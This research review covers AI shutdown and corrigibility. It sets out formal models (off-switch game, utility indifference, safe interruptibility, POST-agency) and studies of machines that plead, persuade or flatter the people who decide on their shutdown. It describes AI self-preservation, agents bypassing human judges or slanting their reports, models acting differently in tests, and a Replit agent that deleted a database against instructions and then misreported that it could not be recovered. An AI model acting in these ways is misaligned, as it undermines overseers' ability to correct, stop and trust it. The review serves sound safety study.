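*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of trouble. The AI could respond by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the outcome, so that it would have no reason to do so.

Soares and colleagues analysed a version in which the payoff for shutting down keeps adjusting to match the payoff the system would expect if nobody pressed the button. They proved that such a system shuts down when told to and will not give up any payoff to change the chance of a press, but the design has two serious faults.

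One problem with making a system indifferent to its own shutdown is that it will also make no effort to keep the shutdown working. If it writes software to run the heavy machinery on a building site, it will not spend a minute making the machinery respond to the stop button.

The other fault gives the system a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose a coin toss will give the system 10 points for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The payoff for shutting down equals whatever the system would expect with the button unpressed, and once the arm exists, an unpressed button always means heads. The system then expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands, so it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news". A more capable system might arrange its own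 shutdown after every bad outcome, perhaps by doing damage until someone pressed the button.

They add that "shut down" is hard to define. For example, a system halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it let go of every crane at once.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch; propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

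Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the person always judges correctly, she stops the plan whenever it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information it lacked.

Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability e. She allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

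0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Waiting for the judge beats acting at once only if the judge's error rate, e, is below 0.4, which is also the robot's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. The two numbers match because the possible gain and loss are equal. In that case, a robot that thinks its plan is probably good will wait only if the judge is less likely to be wrong than the plan is to be bad. For example, a robot that is 99% sure its plan is good will bypass any judge who errs more than 1% of the time.

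Sometimes people would want a robot not to let itself be switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot can also be sure of what people want and be wrong. Its designers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible, because a very unsure robot is not much use. The paper found that this trade-off between uncertainty and usefulness gets worse as the robot has more actions to choose from.

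Uncertainty also helps only if the system is unsure about its goal, not just about how to achieve it. Soares and colleagues had already described a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

The game gives the robot no way to influence the judge, but it is easy to extend to include persuasion. If the judge errs half the time, waiting is worth 1 and acting at once is worth 2. A robot that couldn't reach its switch but could persuade the judge to allow everything would also get 2. With a perfect judge, the same persuasion would reduce the robot's payoff from 6 to 2. So this robot has a reason to persuade only the judges it would otherwise want to bypass, though those may be the easiest to persuade.

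### When the signal may be wrong

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) makes two objections to the game. The first is that a system may not value learning. The proof assumes that the system maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. A system that gives extra weight to the worst case can rationally avoid evidence, because evidence is sometimes misleading. Perfect updating also takes more computation than any real system could manage in general, so a sensible system would allow for mistakes in its own updating.

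The second objection is that even a very small chance of a misleading signal can make it better for the system to act without asking. In Neth's example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking has an expected value of 40.5 if her answer is always right, since she would turn down the one booking in ten that she would dislike. If her answer is wrong with probability e, the expected value of asking is 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

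Alice's answer could be wrong because Rob misheard her, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Better engineering can remove some of these causes. For example, *ShutdownMod* (2026), which turns recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests, lets the agent check a signature to confirm who sent a shutdown request, though this can't show that the sender is right.

Rob might also ask Alice and then ignore her answer, which someone who only wants to learn can do but a system that defers cannot. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

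Rob is doing what is best for Alice given what he believes, but Neth replies that this defends him only if his starting beliefs are reasonable. The game was attractive because the robot would always defer, so designers wouldn't have to describe human preferences correctly in advance. If signals can mislead, designers have to get the robot's starting beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports part of the original argument. It proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, although uncertainty may not be enough.

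### When the system knows something the person doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the perfectly rational person and the shared goal but gives each side private information. In one example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant can see whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

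| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, she can't tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2, so she agrees. The average result is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She then knows that any question is about modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, so the assistant still bypasses her half the time even though its goals are identical to hers.

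If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would always make the right decision, the average would be 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer whenever it can pass on everything it has observed. However, a capable agent may have observed far more than anyone could read. They also prove that limited communication can make the AI defer less than it would with none.

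Giving the person better information can have the same effect. In another version of the example, the assistant always asks her before running code if she knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the assistant runs one kind of code without asking, so when it does ask, she can infer that the code is the other kind. She can then use what she knows about her computer when she answers.

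If the person doesn't draw conclusions from the fact that the assistant asked, giving her more information can make the joint result worse, so the assistant could have a reason to show her less. Even an AI system with good aims may therefore gain by filtering its own reports, which matters for any emergency mode that relies on them.

The best strategy in this model is by definition the best one for the person, but Garber and colleagues note that a model's payoffs may leave out things people care about, so a bypass could still do harm. Their model also assumes a single decision and ignores the demand on the person's attention. In practice, asking takes time, which would give the assistant another reason not to ask.

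### Learning methods that ignore interruptions

A system may also learn by trial and error to avoid its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that one standard learning method, Q-learning, already prevents this, and that another, Sarsa, does so after a small change.

Suppose a warehouse robot can sort parcels indoors for 1.5 points or step outside and load a van for 2. Half the time it steps outside, a person sends it back in, and it earns nothing. Both methods estimate the value of stepping outside from what comes next, but in different ways:

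- Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the robot got to take it. That is loading the van, so stepping outside is worth 2.
- Sarsa uses the action that actually came next. That was loading half the time and returning the other half, so stepping outside is worth 1.

The Sarsa robot therefore learns to stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it, much as traders sell early to avoid a halt. If it could disable the person's remote control, it might learn to do that instead. Designers can fix this by updating its estimate with the action it would have chosen if nobody had interrupted it. Q-learning does not need this change, provided the robot is left uninterrupted often enough to learn the value of loading the van.

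A robot that ignores interruptions also learns nothing from them. If a person calls it inside because of a thunderstorm, it will still go out in the next one. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot treats an interruption as evidence that its plan was bad, and it leaves the switch alone only because an interruption would provide that evidence.

The result is hard to apply to today's language models because companies usually train them with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from what actually happened. Companies could leave interrupted runs out of the training data, but that could reward a model for getting its bad runs interrupted, the same problem as in the example of the coin and the arm.

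### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general version of the problem, which Thorstad sets out in detail. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about it:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
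- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if a gamble swaps one outcome for another that it likes equally.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose later.
- It cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

Such an agent will reliably prevent its off switch from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and it will cause a press if it prefers the reverse. Two further theorems suggest that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will usually have one of these preferences, and that a more patient agent will give up more to get the outcome it prefers.

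Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem doesn't include a request for the agent to stop. A dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it may still drop it when told to. A request could change an agent's choice in two ways. First, it is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the off-switch game. Second, an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had tampered with the button after being asked to stop, which violates the theorem's last assumption.

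This is a fair criticism of using the theorem alone to predict a catastrophe. It is less reassuring to someone designing an off switch, because an agent that listens to requests and cares about people's wishes is the least likely to need one. Neth's objection also applies, since a confident agent may conclude that the request is a mistake.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Thornley's solution distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being unable to rank them. Someone who is exactly indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays a dollar more, but an extra dollar won't sway someone who can't rank a career as a nurse against one as a violinist. The balance that Soares and colleagues studied is like indifference, in that any small change can upset it, whereas an inability to rank the options is much more stable.

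Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent stops. The agent would prefer earning $20 in an hour to earning $10 in an hour, but would have no preference between working for an hour and working for a day. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent ignores how likely each stopping time is and tries to do well whenever it is stopped. It should therefore be *neutral*, which means it won't give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown.

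To train an agent to vary the length of its runs, researchers give it the same task repeatedly and reduce its reward each time it chooses a length it has already chosen. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, by Thornley and colleagues, simple agents that collected coins on a grid learned to do this and still collected coins well in runs of each length.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to larger agents and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. They report that the training cut the average probability of doing so by about half. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, while Llama's started at 0.42 and ended at 0.23. A version of the paper posted on the forum LessWrong covers four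 language models. In that version, the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for conventionally trained models.

The training clearly affected behavior beyond the tasks it used, which is encouraging. But a neutral agent would never give something up to influence its shutdown, and Qwen still did so with a probability of 0.30. The models were also small, and they were answering questions about shutdown rather than working on a long task.

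Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. In one of the grid games, pressing a button makes the game longer. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and two in the long one. A conventional agent chooses the long game and gets two, while a neutral agent picks between the games at random and averages 1.5. If the long game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length.

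The loss is partly intended, since an agent that extends its own run to collect more coins might also resist a shutdown. There is no loss if people decide how long the agent runs. But some ways of staying in operation are harmless and useful. A neutral delivery robot, for example, might not recharge its battery unless its designers counted a flat battery as a pause in the run rather than its end.

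A neutral agent might also build agents that are not neutral and could resist shutdown. Thornley replies that the neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide them, so people could probably find them. This reply is less reassuring when the agent can hide them without sacrificing anything.

Neutrality concerns only when the agent stops, which creates a further problem for emergency modes. If a company withdraws an agent's riskiest tool but lets it keep running, the length of the run may not change, and the agent still prefers to do more in that time. It could therefore accept a full shutdown but resist a milder restriction. A graduated response, which limits the harm from false activations, would need a broader kind of neutrality.

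### Beyond the switch

An AI system that can't touch its off switch may still be able to influence the people who decide whether to use it, or the evidence they rely on. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, models this possibility in three steps. The system makes a decision, a person gives it an instruction, and the system then decides whether to obey. Because the first decision can affect the instruction, a system could obey every instruction it receives and still have prevented the person from telling it to stop.

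| Model | Can the system affect the switch? | Can it affect the evidence or the judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but only as a change in the chance of a press |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Neth | Yes | No, though the judge's signal may be wrong |
| Garber and colleagues | Yes | In part, through what it tells the person and when it asks |
| *Human Control* | Yes, by disobeying | Yes, through its first decision |
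| Orseau and Armstrong | Yes, if it learns to | Not separately |
| Thornley | Yes | Yes, but only as a change in when it stops |

Soares et al. and Thornley treat cutting a wire, deleting a log entry and flattering an operator as the same kind of act, since each changes the chance of a shutdown. This is useful because a goal that gives an agent no reason to do one gives it no reason to do the others. But neutrality about shutdown only rules out giving something up to change that chance, and influencing people may not require giving anything up. An agent that has to write a report for its operators anyway can slant it without using extra resources.

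All of these models also have a single judge. A real decision to stop an AI service might involve its developer, large customers and a minister. To keep running, the system would only need to persuade one who could block the shutdown.

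## Experiments on how AI can influence people who decide on shutdown

An AI system could influence the people who decide on its shutdown through their feelings, its advice, or the evidence they rely on. The off-switch game does not model any of this, but psychologists have measured some of it. Their experiments mostly show how easily people give way to a machine, not whether an AI system would try to make them do so. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, so it would be unwise to assume that none would try.

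### A robot that begs

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all of them students, each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot called Nao. They planned a week's activities with Nao and played a question game. An instructor then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch Nao off if they liked. Nao begged about half of them not to, saying it was scared that it would not get light again. An experimenter in another room controlled everything Nao said.

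Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. People who switched the robot off took an average of 10 seconds after hearing the plea and 4.7 seconds without it. Because the sample is small, the true share of people who would leave the robot on after a plea could be from about 19% to 45%.

A friendly robot was not significantly harder to switch off than a businesslike one. People hesitated longest, about 14 seconds on average, when the robot, Nao, had been businesslike and then pleaded to stay on. Horstmann and colleagues think the plea clashed with the impression people had formed. If so, software that had never shown any emotion could make an operator hesitate by pleading.

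Leaving Nao on broke no rule, and some participants gave that as their reason. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, ran a stricter version, telling 106 students beforehand to switch the robot off at the end. After the robot made a similar plea, 35 did not switch it off. The share was about the same whether the student had supervised the robot, worked with it as an equal or only talked to it (29% to 36%, according to Őrsi (2024), in *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*). But every student heard the plea, so the experiment can't show how many would have hesitated without it. The 35 also seem to include students who only told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do.

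Őrsi and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which Bartneck and others told participants that switching off a robot would erase its memory and personality. All the participants still switched it off, but they took almost three times as long when the robot had been clever and agreeable.

If a plea stops about 30% of people from ordering a shutdown, it matters a lot how many officials must agree to one. If three officials must all agree, and each has a 30% chance of refusing independently, the chance that at least one blocks the shutdown is about 66%. If any one of them can order it alone, the shutdown is blocked only if all three refuse, and the chance of that is under 3%. However, the same plea would probably reach all three, so their refusals would not be fully independent.

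A machine can affect the people switching it off even if it says nothing. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had seemed to watch them sort screws. When the motors all cut out at once, as they normally do, most students described the arm as having died. When it slowly folded up first, most said it went to sleep. A company could similarly make people less reluctant to shut down an AI system, for example by labelling the button "pause" if the model file will be kept.

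### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). User protests under the hashtag #keep4o led OpenAI to bring the model back for paying customers within days, and it stayed in service for about six more months. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice, and did not reverse the decision when users protested a second time.

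*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the first protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users.

These studies are evidence that users were attached to GPT-4o. They contain no evidence of intent by the model, such as organising the protest or asking users to defend it. GPT-4o did write its own eulogy at the GPT-5 launch, but OpenAI had asked for one. People also mourn machines that cannot ask for anything. Oberlender and Erel cite a study of Twitter messages about the end of the Mars rover Opportunity, in which people often used the same kind of language as for a human death.

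A model can become hard to withdraw even if it has no goal of staying in use. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its removal. Companies train models partly on what users like, and in April 2025 OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. If companies retire only the models that users don't defend, the remaining models will tend to be the ones that people are reluctant to lose.

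OpenAI (2026) justified the final retirement of GPT-4o partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because people who didn't pay could not choose the model. Even 0.1% could be a lot of people, since ChatGPT has more than 700 million weekly users. OpenAI was not responding to an emergency in August 2025, so it was free to change its mind. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether users could stop an urgent shutdown, but it suggests that they could shorten a precautionary one.

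### Apps that respond to a goodbye with pressure to stay

Some companion apps, which offer users an artificial friend or partner, pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of them. GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Five apps replied manipulatively 37% of the time on average, for instance by making the user feel guilty or by ignoring the goodbye. Rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation designed for mental wellness, gave no manipulative replies.

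The tactics also worked on real people. In an experiment with 1,161 American adults, those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average, while those whose chatbot replied that it wanted to "say one more thing" stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Curiosity explained much of that increase. Some other tactics made people angry enough to argue back. In a sample of people who kept chatting after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

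A delay of 82 seconds would usually matter little in an AI emergency. At the average rate of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an AI system could take three or four more actions in that time. An operator who keeps putting off ending a conversation could do more harm, because each reply is another chance for the AI to change the operator's mind. The absence of manipulation in Flourish suggests that such manipulation depends largely on design. A company could have its AI system acknowledge a shutdown notice with a fixed message instead of a reply composed by the model.

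### How well AI argues

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main studies, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or human persuader who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

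| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions, who had time to prepare and could earn cash bonuses. The AI seems to have had an advantage mainly because it supplied more information. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Limiting an AI system to short, slow messages about its own shutdown would therefore reduce its influence on the people deciding, though it might still argue as well as a champion debater.

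Earlier research found no such advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing AI-written and human-written messages and found almost no difference in persuasiveness (0.02 standard deviations, 95% range −0.05 to 0.09). Newer models and live conversation may both explain the change.

Checking an AI system's facts would not be enough to protect the person deciding on a shutdown. In the experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of the chatbot's claims passed an accuracy threshold, so it persuaded people mostly with true information. An AI system could argue against a shutdown in the same way, by listing every hospital that would lose service and leaving out the reasons for concern. In the same study, telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. An emergency procedure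 could easily include such a warning.

A change in someone's stated opinion may not change what they do, and the evidence on this conflicts. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Talking it over with ChatGPT or another person made no detectable difference to the split. The 572 participants included the human advisers, so the study could have missed a small effect. Getting advice also differs from hearing a fundraising appeal. An operator who asks a model for a neutral assessment may be less likely to be swayed than one who lets it argue its case, provided the assessment is neutral.

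### Following advice that is wrong

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. If an AI monitor tells operators whether to activate an emergency mode, operators who make an error of omission fail to activate it when it is needed.

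*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to ignore a bad AI adviser. Participants answered hard two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of the questions with an AI model, and could then change their answers. The researchers told some of the models to always argue for the wrong answer.

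When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 21% of the time and the consistently right one 67%. Without this feedback, the wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, at least as often as the right one. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to persuasion. The questions were so hard that people answering alone did no better than chance, so experts working in their own field would probably be harder to persuade.

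Operators get very little feedback on their decisions about shutdown. After shutting a system down, they usually don't learn what it would have done otherwise. If they take the system's advice to keep it running and see nothing go wrong, they can't tell whether the advice was good or they were lucky. Drills with known answers could supply some of the missing feedback.

<!-- Editor: the research for this section found no 2026 system cards or evaluators' reports on the honesty of AI self-reports, and no studies that measure how repeated false alarms reduce people's response, so those findings are still missing. The passage on Replit was written from general knowledge and still needs a source. -->

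AI can mislead experts too. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Systematically biased AI recommendations made their diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise increase it. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. A duty engineer could write down "stop" or "continue", with a reason, before opening the model's assessment. It is unclear whether the pressure of an emergency makes over-reliance worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

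### What false alarms do to people

People can also rely on a machine too little, and *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms are often the reason. Operators who matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability would respond to only a quarter of the alarms if a quarter were real.

This would be a poor strategy when a missed emergency does far more harm than a false activation. In the earlier example, only 9% of the monitor's alarms are real, so operators who behaved like this would ignore 91% of all alarms. Unless they could tell which ones were real, they would miss 91% of the emergencies the monitor detected.

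Operators would probably cope better with false alarms if they could quickly check each alarm against their own evidence, because they would not have to guess which alarms to ignore.

### When the AI writes the evidence

An AI system that writes the account of an incident can influence the decision without arguing for anything. In 2024 Google reported that its security staff wrote incident summaries 51% faster when an AI model produced the first draft, and that reviewers rated the AI's summaries higher than human ones. A person still checked each draft, but omissions are harder to notice than false statements.

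Relying on an agent's account of its own actions is riskier still. In July 2025 a programming agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, but the customer tried anyway and got it back. The agent may not have meant to deceive him, since models often state guesses as facts, but its report would still have misled someone deciding how to respond.

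One case can't show how often agents misreport what they have done. For an emergency mode, developers would need to publish how often agents' reports are accurate when something has gone wrong. They can measure this by setting up failures whose details they already know. Average accuracy across all tasks would be the wrong measure, because if something goes seriously wrong in 1% of an agent's tasks, the agent could misreport every one of those incidents and still report honestly 99% of the time.

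Even those results might not carry over to real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. A model that recognised a staged failure might report it more carefully than a real one, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in laboratory tests than on the road.

### How far the laboratory is from a real emergency

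The laboratory studies can establish cause and effect because researchers randomly assign who hears a plea or gets bad advice. But the participants are mostly students and paid volunteers with little at stake. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that persuasion research has mostly covered public policy, with American and British participants. Trained operators with written rules and colleagues beside them would probably give in less often. However, people who had worked with the machine for a year or would lose money if it stopped might be more reluctant to shut it down, and the experiments included no such people.

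The field cases have real stakes, but they do not show an AI persuading the people who decide on its shutdown. OpenAI reversed its decision about GPT-4o because of its customers, not because of anything the model argued. Replit's agent gave its customer false information after an accident, but nobody was deciding whether to shut it down.

Researchers have also begun to test what models say about their own shutdown. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a rubric for judging whether a model accepts news of its shutdown or resists, for example by pleading, bargaining or asking the user to object on its behalf. Sentimental language alone doesn't count as resistance, but a real attempt to delay does, even if it is polite. The rubric doesn't measure whether the model's response changes a reader's mind.

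None of these studies had an AI system argue about a real emergency activation with the people responsible for ordering it. A company could come fairly close with a drill in which duty engineers receive the records of a past or staged incident and the AI system comments in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. The company could then compare how often and how quickly the engineers stopped the system with and without its comments. Some of the incidents should be false alarms, because it is useful for an AI system to talk an engineer out of an unnecessary shutdown.
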